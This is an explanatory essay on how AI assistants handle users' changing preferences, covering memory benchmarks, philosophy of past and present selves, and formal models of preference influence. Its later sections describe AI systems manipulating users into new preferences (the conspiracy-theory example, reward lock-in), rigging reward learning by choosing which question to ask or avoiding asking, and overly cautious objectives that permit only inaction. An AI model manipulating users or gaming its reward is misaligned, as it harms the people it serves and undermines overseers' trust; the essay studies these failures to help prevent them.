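AI assistants often fail even when they have an accurate model of the user's preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ordered food, chose restaurants and booked travel for 56 simulated users. The best agent, based on the now superseded Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of the tasks on average. When the researchers gave the models each user's true preferences, Claude models still averaged only 51.2% and DeepSeek models 52.7%.

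Some failures were mistakes in using the booking tools, but in a detailed analysis of two DeepSeek models, most errors involved preferences. The agents often chose a popular or highly rated option over one that suited the user. For example, Dana's assistant could have learned that she wants to be home for bedtime and still book a late flight because the airline has the best reviews.

Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in how models write. When told what the user wanted, the models nearly always selected the right setting, but they didn't always follow it. One model selected the setting for hiding its reasoning, then added a section with three reasons for its suggestion. When the models selected correctly, 60% of replies were satisfactory for the five hardest settings, which included short answers and few alternatives, compared with 95% for the rest.

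### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

The notes file that helped models follow changes in preferences also led them to apply preferences too widely. When a user wanted different behaviour at work and at home, models with the notes file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for models with no memory. For example, one user had asked the assistant to handle personal tasks one at a time. The notes file listed this as a general rule, so the assistant followed it at work too.

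*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a more serious version, in which a remembered trait affects an unrelated decision. In one scenario, the assistant remembers that the user skims novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it runs a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. Dana's assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it chose the cheapest backup plan for her employer's customer records because she saves money on airfares.

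The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios, in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They ran each one with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's life, and with memories that showed a trait such as thrift or impatience. They then counted how many of the settings that mattered for the task became worse than with no memories. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of these settings got worse with the trait memories, and 5% to 12% got worse with the neutral ones. Newer versions have since replaced all eight models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

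These figures show how bad the problem can get, not how often it occurs. A language model revised each scenario up to four times to produce the largest possible effect on GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the settings they were meant to influence. When the researchers reduced that overlap by using memories written for a different scenario about the same trait, the effect was 85% as large as before for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

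Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the original scenarios, where personal life and work had no connection. In harder cases, where relevant memories were less obvious, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For example, when a user asks for help planning meals, it could discard the fact that they follow the philosopher Peter Singer, which suggests that they are vegetarian.

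Newer models have a milder form of the same problem in everyday advice. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user makes the same request and has the same preference, but the preference should affect only one of the answers. The models were available in September 2026 and included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all of which now have newer versions. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. Both answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs.

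In one example, Claude Opus 5 recognised the appropriate answer among several options but did not give it in its own reply. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asked what to order at a market, but had only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. The model told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. When it had to pick from four written replies, it chose the one recommending the urn coffee.

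The intended answer in this example is open to dispute, because someone who drinks *only* hand-poured coffee might agree with Claude. The scoring also left out answers that gave one recommendation for each possible situation, although a user might find them helpful. Even so, the problem was common in every model. With a stricter instruction, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations 54% of the time, down from 71%.

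Memory systems can also lead assistants to treat fiction as fact. Xiao and colleagues tested whether an assistant could ignore details from role-play when helping with a real task, such as writing a résumé for a professional who had once pretended to be a student. GPT-4.1 mini did so 26% of the time. Adding a memory system lowered its score in all seven cases, to between 14% and 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84% without a memory system, so the problem also depends on the model.

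### Memory in the products people use

None of these studies tested the memory features that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini offer their users. The researchers gave models full histories or connected them to separate memory systems such as Mem0, so the companies' products could do better or worse.

Dana can open ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers and change "takes one stop to save money" to "wants nonstops since the baby was born". This gives the assistant the kind of direct statement that helped both models in HorizonBench. She may still have to repeat it, because GPT-6 Astra often chose the wrong reply even after such a statement. ChatGPT could also still use her old remarks about cheap flights from past chats.

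A readable summary is less useful for catching memories that affect unrelated decisions. The entry "Likes to save money" would be accurate, so Dana would have no reason to correct it. Dabas and colleagues point out that when an assistant uses other software, the user usually doesn't check each setting. Dana might therefore never learn that the entry had influenced the backup plan.

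## When someone has changed, does the earlier or the later preference count?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to ask which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve when they conflict over time. Remembering more wouldn't answer this question, because the assistant already has both instructions and knows which is newer.

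The answer seems to depend on why Alice changed her instruction. Perhaps her doctor found that the worrying test results belonged to another patient. Perhaps it is 10 p.m. on a Friday, she is hungry, and she has regretted each of her last five late-night burgers. Or perhaps, over two years, she has come to care more about eating out with friends than about living as long as possible.

### The case for the present Alice

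The simplest view is that the assistant should do what Alice wants now. She is a competent adult, and it is her dinner. She can object if the assistant refuses, but nobody is left to object if it places the order, because she gave the earlier instruction herself and has just withdrawn it. Similarly, someone who has received a promise can usually release the person who made it.

Old wishes can also seem irrelevant to a decision. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, cites the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Another philosopher, Richard Hare, wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy. He imagined being offered that job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asked whether his old ambition should count at all.

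Pettigrew thinks the earlier preference can sometimes count. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place to her earlier efforts, so Pettigrew finds it reasonable for her to give some weight to what she wanted when she made them. Similarly, if Alice is well enough to enjoy a burger because she spent a year on a strict diet, she has some reason to consider the goal she had then. But that reason is for Alice to weigh, and it doesn't follow that her assistant may enforce it.

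The claim that nobody else can object is also hasty, because an older Alice, who can't voice an objection yet, will suffer most of the harm from the food.

### The case for the earlier Alice

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of precommitment in the 1950s, and the philosopher Jon Elster later made Ulysses its best-known example.

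Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, works through a more ordinary case. Someone wants to look at social media for five minutes but knows how their preferences will change after logging on:

| Time | Most preferred | Second | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | 5 minutes | None | 30 minutes |
| 1:05 p.m., if logged on | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | None |
| 1:31 p.m. | 5 minutes | None | 30 minutes |

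If this person logs on and follows their preferences at each moment, they end up with the outcome they least wanted at 1:00. If they foresee this and stay away, they get their second choice. An app that logs them off after five minutes gives them their first choice, minus whatever the app costs. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests serves the same purpose as the app.

The app removes the option that the person will want at 1:05, and many philosophers think that removing someone's options reduces their autonomy. Pettigrew points out that the app does take away some autonomy if autonomy belongs to the self at a given moment, but that installing it may be a way of exercising autonomy if autonomy belongs to the whole person.

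The example favours binding partly because the person's original preference returns at 1:31. Alice's original preference also returns, since she regrets her late-night burgers by morning. If her priorities have changed for good, however, she won't later side with her earlier self. Always enforcing earlier plans would also be absurd because, as Pettigrew notes, anyone who once made a plan for their whole life could never rationally abandon it.

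In his book, Pettigrew denies that temptation changes a person's values. Someone who takes another chocolate may still care more about health than pleasure, but act on an urge instead of those values. This would explain why temptation feels like a conflict. It would also mean that refusing Alice's order at 10 p.m. serves the values she has at that moment. But an assistant could dismiss any request by calling it an urge. Alice's five earlier regrets are evidence that she is acting on one, while the unhealthiness of burgers isn't evidence of that.

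Derek Parfit gives a stronger case for the earlier self, in an example that Pettigrew retells. Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel. Years later he loses them and asks her to cancel the document. Parfit thinks that Anna should refuse, because the older Pyotr is, in a morally important sense, not the man she made the promise to, and so can't release her from it.

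Unlike a late-night urge, Pyotr's change lasts, so if Parfit is right, an earlier self can sometimes bind a later one even after a genuine change of values. But the example is persuasive partly because the peasants would lose their land. Suppose the young Pyotr had only made Anna promise never to let him move to a comfortable house in town, which is a closer parallel to Alice's dinner. The argument for holding the older man to that promise would be much weaker.

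### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors face a more serious version of the question. People can write an advance directive to set out how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. Some patients with dementia later seem content with a life that they wrote they would not want. The best-known dispute about such cases is between the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser.

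Much of the debate concerns Margo, a real patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) describes her case. Margo listened to the same songs repeatedly and couldn't remember her carers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting and was strikingly happy. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had refused any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia, and that she now has a treatable illness. Should her doctors treat it?

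Dworkin thinks an earlier preference can still count after the person has forgotten it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a song. Critical interests are interests in having the things one values come true, whether or not one experiences them. A sailor who cared about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and Dworkin thinks it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after his death. Margo's wish to avoid a life she considered undignified was also a critical interest, and in his view it remains hers although she has forgotten it.

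He also appeals to autonomy, which he values because it lets people live by their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so he thinks we respect her autonomy by following the decisions she made when she could. He calls this "precedent autonomy".

Dresser replies that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that an earlier wish went unfulfilled, but ending Margo's life would not change the past. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, she would have doctors assess the patient's current interests. Dignity and privacy may mean little to someone with severe dementia, so honouring an old directive could do that person serious harm. Dresser's *Advance Care Planning* also gives reasons for limiting directives, which include barriers to informed choice and people's poor ability to predict what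 life with dementia will be like.

Much of the dispute is about whether an outcome can be good for someone who can no longer care about it. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, takes a position between the two sides. She thinks a patient's present wishes have authority as long as the patient can still value things, even if they need help acting on those values. One of her examples is a woman who couldn't name the day of the week or find the bathroom, but volunteered for research because she believed in helping others.

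It may also matter how the values changed. The ethicist Karin Jongsma argues that patients with dementia don't choose which values to forget, so the ones that remain shouldn't override their earlier decisions. Sergeant answers that nobody chooses most of their values, which come from parents, schooling and chance. He imagines Carl, who cared for a grandmother with dementia and then told his doctor not to prolong his own life if he ever stopped recognising his family. A car crash erases Carl's memories of her illness. When someone reminds him of his instruction, he says it no longer matters to him. Sergeant thinks the doctor should accept this, although Carl didn't choose the change. But Carl can still weigh the decision, which makes his case easier than Margo's.

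Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, defend the earlier preference by distinguishing values that someone has revoked from values that have merely disappeared. A person who starts using a wheelchair may reconsider what makes life good and revoke an old opinion. Severe dementia takes away the ability to reconsider, so on their view the old values still apply.

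A Dutch woman, known by the pseudonym Mrs. Cornel, had requested euthanasia in a directive if dementia meant that she could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2016, a doctor euthanized her without telling her that she was about to die. Mrs. Cornel had often said that she wanted to die, but the doctor asked three times whether to help her, and she never said yes. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the doctor's acquittal in April 2020. The case supports the earlier self less strongly than it may appear to, because everyone the doctor consulted agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably. Margo was happy, so following her directive would require a stronger argument.

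Even Dworkin's argument would not justify an assistant overruling Alice. He gives the earlier self authority only after a person has lost the general capacity for autonomy, and he thinks being unable to handle one complicated decision isn't enough. Alice still has that general capacity. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but both give reasons to let a competent Alice change her own diet.

### Giving every self a weight

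Instead of choosing between the earlier and the later self, Pettigrew proposes to count them all. He treats a person as a kind of company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of the others, using a weighted average of everyone's values:

U(x) = α₁U₁(x) + α₂U₂(x) + … + αₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how good self i considers the outcome x, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

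In his main example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values independence, so police work doesn't appeal to her. But she knows that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace and that she would probably come to like the job. Suppose that conservation work is worth 6 to all her selves. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to the police officer she would become. If that future self has weight α, police work scores

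2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α

This is more than 6 if α is greater than 1/4, so Aneri should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

The same method works for Alice. Suppose the earlier Alice would rate a refusal 10 points above the fast food, and the present Alice rates the fast food 4 points above a refusal. If we leave out her future selves, refusal scores higher when 10α > 4(1 − α), where α is the earlier Alice's weight, so α must be more than 2/7, or about 29%. The calculation assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which is hard to establish.

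Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that fix how much weight a person should give to their past, present and future selves. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present self through shared memories, similar values or sacrifices that benefit it. In his example, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign but knows that when he retires he will want to keep the money. Pettigrew concludes that Fernando should sign, because his retired self has such different values and so gets less weight.

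In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) tests this reasoning by reversing the example. Fernanda wants to commit a tenth of her pension to quirky portraits, but she knows that she will later prefer to give it to charity. By the same argument, she should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and so deserve more weight. Pettigrew's formula could accommodate that too, so the answer depends on the weights, and the formula can't determine which weights are right.

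An assistant has a further difficulty, because giving more weight to selves closer to the present one makes the answer depend on when Alice is deciding. This weighting favoured eating well when she gave her first instruction and favours the burger today. Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should choose at a given moment, but the assistant has instructions from two moments and would first have to decide which Alice sets the weights. His comparison with a chief executive suggests it should be the present Alice, who is in charge but can take her earlier wishes into account.

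### When an experience changes the standard

Dana's values changed when she had a child, and she could have foreseen this. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls parenthood a transformative experience because people can't fully know beforehand what it will be like, and it changes some of the core values they would judge it by. So someone deciding whether to have a child can reach one answer using their present values and the opposite answer using the values they would have as a parent.

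Wijsbek and Nys think not knowing what parenthood is like is a less serious problem than it sounds. We can talk to parents, watch how they live and allow for how they differ from us. This helps us predict what parenthood is like, but it doesn't settle whether to judge that life by the values we have before it or after it.

One suggestion is to ask which set of values the person would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that this preference often changes too. Someone without children may be glad that they put friends first, then become a parent and be glad that they put the child first.

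Later satisfaction doesn't settle the matter either. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romance. He knows he will get caught up in whichever he reads and be equally glad he chose it. That gladness gives him no reason to pick the thriller when he would much rather read the romance now. The influence that changes someone can also produce their approval, as when the assistant convinces Dana that good parents never accept a layover. In a more sinister example from Pettigrew, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child, and the new parent comes to love the child so much that they are glad the government used those methods.

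### What more information can settle

When someone's preference changes because they learned something, it works well for an assistant to serve the preference they would have if they knew all the relevant facts. If Alice's test results belonged to someone else, the earlier Alice would have withdrawn her instruction had she known. Given the same information, the earlier and later Alice agree, so the assistant can order the food without choosing between them.

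Some apparent changes of taste come from changes in circumstances. Pettigrew mentions a person who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety. They may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and at ninety the rollercoaster only makes them feel sick.

With drift, by contrast, Alice may have gradually come to care more about meals with friends without learning anything new. The earlier and later Alice could read the same medical studies and agree about every risk, yet still disagree about how many years of life the meals are worth, and more facts wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

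Pettigrew explains the difference between beliefs and values by imagining someone who decides for a group. The others can complain if she considers only her own values, but not if she relies on her own beliefs after treating theirs as evidence, because they all want to get the facts right. Similarly, a person's current beliefs can reflect what their earlier selves knew, but their current values don't automatically reflect what those selves wanted. Someone who thinks there is one correct set of values would disagree and count Alice's drift as either progress or error. Pettigrew considers that view implausibly strong.

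Transformative experiences create another problem for informed preferences. Dana may have to have a child to know exactly what it is like, and by then she has a parent's values. There is no neutral answer to what a fully informed Dana would want, because getting the information changes the values she uses to judge it.

### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that when a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it becomes unclear what aligning a system with those preferences means. They would instead hold the system to norms that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would be expected to act as a good assistant would.

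Helpers with different duties might therefore treat Alice differently, even though her preferences are the same in each case. A waiter should bring the burger. A personal assistant might mention her earlier instruction and then place the order. A clinic she joined because she can't control her eating may have good reason to hold her to a programme, especially if she agreed to its rules and can leave.

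Carroll and colleagues give some support to this approach. They suspect there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change, but observe that people still manage to help each other in ways they find acceptable. An assistant might be able to do so too. But the dispute here is over which norms an assistant should follow when it has a standing order to refuse. If Alice's contract with the company specifies whether she can cancel the order at any time or only after a day's delay, the assistant has an answer. Someone still has to decide which contract is fair, and will need the arguments about earlier and later selves to do so.

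### Choices in which a person commits

The philosopher Ruth Chang also thinks that preferences are the wrong target, because someone can be well informed and consistent and still have bad preferences. In her draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she proposes that AI systems work with values directly and bring in a human for hard choices.

Chang holds that a choice is hard when the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better overall and they aren't equally good either. A long, careful life and a shorter one full of good dinners may be like this for Alice. Slightly tastier dinners wouldn't settle her choice, as they would if the two lives were equally good. In such cases, Chang argues, people can commit themselves to one option and so help to make themselves the kind of person for whom it is right, and their values develop through these choices.

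If Chang is right, an assistant can't find the answer by predicting Alice's wants more accurately, because until Alice commits herself there is nothing to predict. This is a strong reason to leave such choices to Alice, but it helps less in deciding which of her two instructions to follow. She may have committed herself to health when she gave the first one, and Chang's view needs an account of when a later commitment cancels an earlier one. Eating a single burger is also rarely a choice about what kind of life to lead. Margo can no longer make the commitment that her doctors would need.

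### Where the positions agree

The table applies the main positions to Alice's possible reasons for changing her instruction, and to Margo.

| Case | Follow the present self | Enforce a precommitment | Weigh all the selves | Follow the norms of the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's test results were a mistake | Order | Order | Order | Order |
| She has an urge she usually regrets | Order, unless the urge conflicts with her present values | Refuse | Refuse, if her values haven't changed | Depends on what she agreed to |
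| Her priorities have changed for good | Order | Order, unless she meant to rule out such a change | Usually order | Order, perhaps after a reminder |
| Margo is happy but refused treatment in advance | Treat | Don't treat | Depends on the weights | Depends on medical norms |

They all agree about the mistaken test results, and they mostly agree that a competent adult may change her priorities when the decision mainly affects her. They disagree more about the late-night burger, partly because they disagree about whether an urge is a preference. The hardest case for an assistant is a lasting change that the person foresaw and tried to forbid, as Pyotr did. If Alice had said "refuse me even if I sincerely stop caring about my health", a defender of precommitment would want the assistant to refuse, while a defender of the present self would say that she never had the power to give such an order.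 The second view seems more plausible when only her own dinner is at stake, because enforcing the order would permanently bind a competent woman to values she no longer holds.

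## What does a system do if it is built to satisfy past, present or future preferences?

Once developers have decided which of Alice's preferences should count, they must then turn that decision into an objective, a quantity that training increases. Carroll and colleagues continue her story to show how this can go wrong. Suppose the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant reminders to eat vegetables, so the assistant learns to soothe her. She ends up eating badly, but she is sincerely content and approves of the assistant, even though this result would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

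More generally, an objective that counts later preferences can reward a system for changing them.

### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues study this question with the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. In an MDP, the system takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A fixed reward function scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score.

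A DR-MDP adds the person's state of mind, θ. In earlier sections θ was a list of weights, but here it covers everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods. Two parts of the model change:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind. Because T depends on the action aₜ, the system can affect what the person will want. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so Dana the student and Dana the parent can score the same flight differently, and each can score flights that the other takes.

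If θ is part of the state and a single reward function depends on it, layovers can score well while Dana is a student and badly once she is a parent. This approach assumes that each moment should be judged by the person's state of mind at that moment, but people also care about how others treat them in states of mind they aren't in. For example, someone can object now to being manipulated into happiness later, even if their later self would give that life the highest rating.

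Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer who has chosen an objective can always rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state. The proof takes the objective as given, so it doesn't help the designer choose one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. Each version of Bob scores both actions:

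| Who is judging | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

No policy is best by both reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem "normatively ambiguous".

Under the real-time objective, the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step, based on his state of mind at the time. Natural Bob hates the first conspiracy theory and scores it −100, but it changes him, and he then gives each later one +100.

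| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob gives the system a higher score if it plans at least three steps ahead. Natural Bob would score the ten-step plan at −1,000, but the objective uses his preferences only for the first step.

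A system that optimizes the real-time objective can even act against a preference that every version of a person shares. In another example, a person at first gives 5 points to the system doing nothing and 0 to it influencing them. Once influenced, they give 25 points to doing nothing and 20 to influence. They prefer doing nothing by 5 points both before and after. But because influence raises their score for both actions by 20 points, influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points over three steps, while doing nothing throughout earns 15.

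A system also can't tell from the scores alone whether its influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Bob and to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. An objective that uses only the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, although many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. A designer could add information to tell the cases apart, but would have to foresee every such case in a real user's life.

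### Serving the preferences a person starts with

An obvious remedy is to evaluate every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts in his natural state, the system never shows him a conspiracy theory, because it gets no reward for turning him into someone who likes them.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. Under the same objective, the system should then keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his natural state and asked it to stop, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him in the same state of mind, he would express the same preferences again.

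Serving a person's initial preferences can also turn them into someone who dislikes the result. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Derek's initial reward function ranks poetry highest, so the assistant encourages him to become a poet and remain one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 at every step. The assistant gains nothing from this change in his preferences, which is a side effect of the life he initially wanted.

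### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the score that someone in state of mind θ would give to step t. θ₀ is the person's initial state of mind, θₜ the one at step t, and θ_H the final one. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the corresponding formula.

| Objective | Formula | Appeal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
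| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment judges it | Converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so it converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Gives no credit for making someone easier to please | Locks in a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist, and makes Derek miserable |
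| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the system) × rₜ(θ) | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Still makes Derek a poet, and can't count improvements that the system brings about |
| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | Can't plan to profit from a later change | Ignores delayed harm, and still makes Derek a poet |
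| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen θ* | Works well if θ* is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No θ does worse than if the system did nothing, and no other such policy is better for one θ without being worse for another | Harms nobody by their own standards | May allow only inaction |

The real-time objective resembles the philosophical position, described earlier, of serving the present self, and the initial objective resembles that of enforcing a precommitment. Several objectives also resemble existing training methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are closest to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's finished answers, is closer to the final objective. Learning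 someone's reward function once and then training a system to maximise it can amount to the initial objective. Carroll and colleagues warn that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Kanwal and Tran, whose proposal builds on this model, trace manipulation, lock-in and excessive caution to the choice of which preferences count.

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek, Diana and two further examples. They judged informally that only the constrained real-time and ParetoUD objectives never led to clearly undesirable behaviour. For Bob, Derek and Diana, the best policy under both of these objectives was to do nothing.

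### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Influencing Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so a developer might hope to prevent it by having the system plan fewer steps ahead. To test this idea, Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone if the person's states of mind follow a different course than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so an assistant that changes Derek only in the course of serving his ambition still influences him.

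They prove a theorem about the real-time objective in cases with two states of mind, no randomness and a one-way change. If the long-run average score per step can be higher after the change than it can be without it, the best policy causes the change whenever the horizon is long enough. The initial loss in score happens only once, while the gain keeps growing.

In a version of Bob's case where he can't change back, influencing him gains the system 90 points per step in the long run, because he gives 100 instead of 10. If the first conspiracy theory lost the system 10,000 points instead of 100, influence would still raise its total score once it planned 113 steps ahead. A stronger initial objection therefore only increases how far ahead the system must plan for this to happen. The theorem also applies to welcome changes, such as a tutor teaching a student to enjoy mathematics.

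A short horizon rules out some kinds of influence. A system that plans two steps ahead can't carry out a scheme that takes ten, and it won't accept an early loss for a later gain. But it also ignores later losses. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement than real news today but leaves readers disillusioned with every recommendation that follows. A system that considers only the next click always picks the clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may create another problem, because it could allow a recommender to discover that addicted users watch more.

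It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. Although it chooses one video at a time, its predictions come from what earlier viewers did after each recommendation, so they include the effects of everything that followed. Each time the site retrains on new sessions and recommends accordingly, it improves its policy for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, the site ends up with the policy a long-term planner would have chosen. Real predictions contain errors and viewers' habits shift, so it is unclear how closely real sites approach that policy.

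### Letting every version of a person object

ParetoUD takes a different approach. It allows influence, but only if every state of mind that the person could reach considers the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total score as judged by θ. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another.

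Each conspiracy theory leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so he rejects every policy that includes one, and only inaction remains. Tired Diana rejects the nudges in the same way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful action passes the test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

The test works better when the person's possible selves all dislike the status quo. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI system can persuade them to do either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so both careers pass, but ParetoUD gives no way to choose between them. Dana's assistant would have the same problem if the student and the parent both preferred any flight to missing the trip. The one-stop and the nonstop would both pass, and the assistant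 still wouldn't know which to book.

### Choosing the question to get an easier goal

An assistant can give itself an easier goal without changing Dana's mind. Suppose she would say yes to both "Do you want to save money?" and "Do you want to be home for bedtime?", and the assistant adopts whichever goal she confirms first. Cheap flights are common and flights that would get her home by bedtime are rare, so it expects to score 10 on saving money and 1 on getting her home. If it maximises its expected score, it will ask about money first.

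Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse systems that act while still learning their reward function. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. The child can ask either parent and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 points for being a banker, and the doctor's gives 1 point for being a doctor.

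A learning process is "riggable" if the system's choice of actions changes the reward function it will learn on average:

expected reward function = Σ P(history | policy) × P(R | history) × R

The sum runs over all possible histories and reward functions R. If the sum is the same for every policy, the process is "unriggable". A stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", means that the right reward function is a fact about the world that the system's actions can reveal but not determine.

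| What the parents would say | Type of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each parent is equally likely to say "banker", but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides |

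In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, even if doing so loses 1 point under both reward functions, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. The child accepts a loss that is pointless by both the banker and the doctor reward functions in order to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable system never does this, and that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

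A riggable system may also avoid asking. In a small simulated version of the example, an agent could walk to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and it lost 0.1 points with each step. The agent had the information that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until it asked, its learning rule gave the two careers equal weight. Under that rule, taking the money without asking was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points, while asking would have left the agent with a goal worth at most 1. It learned to take the money without asking, which scored −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

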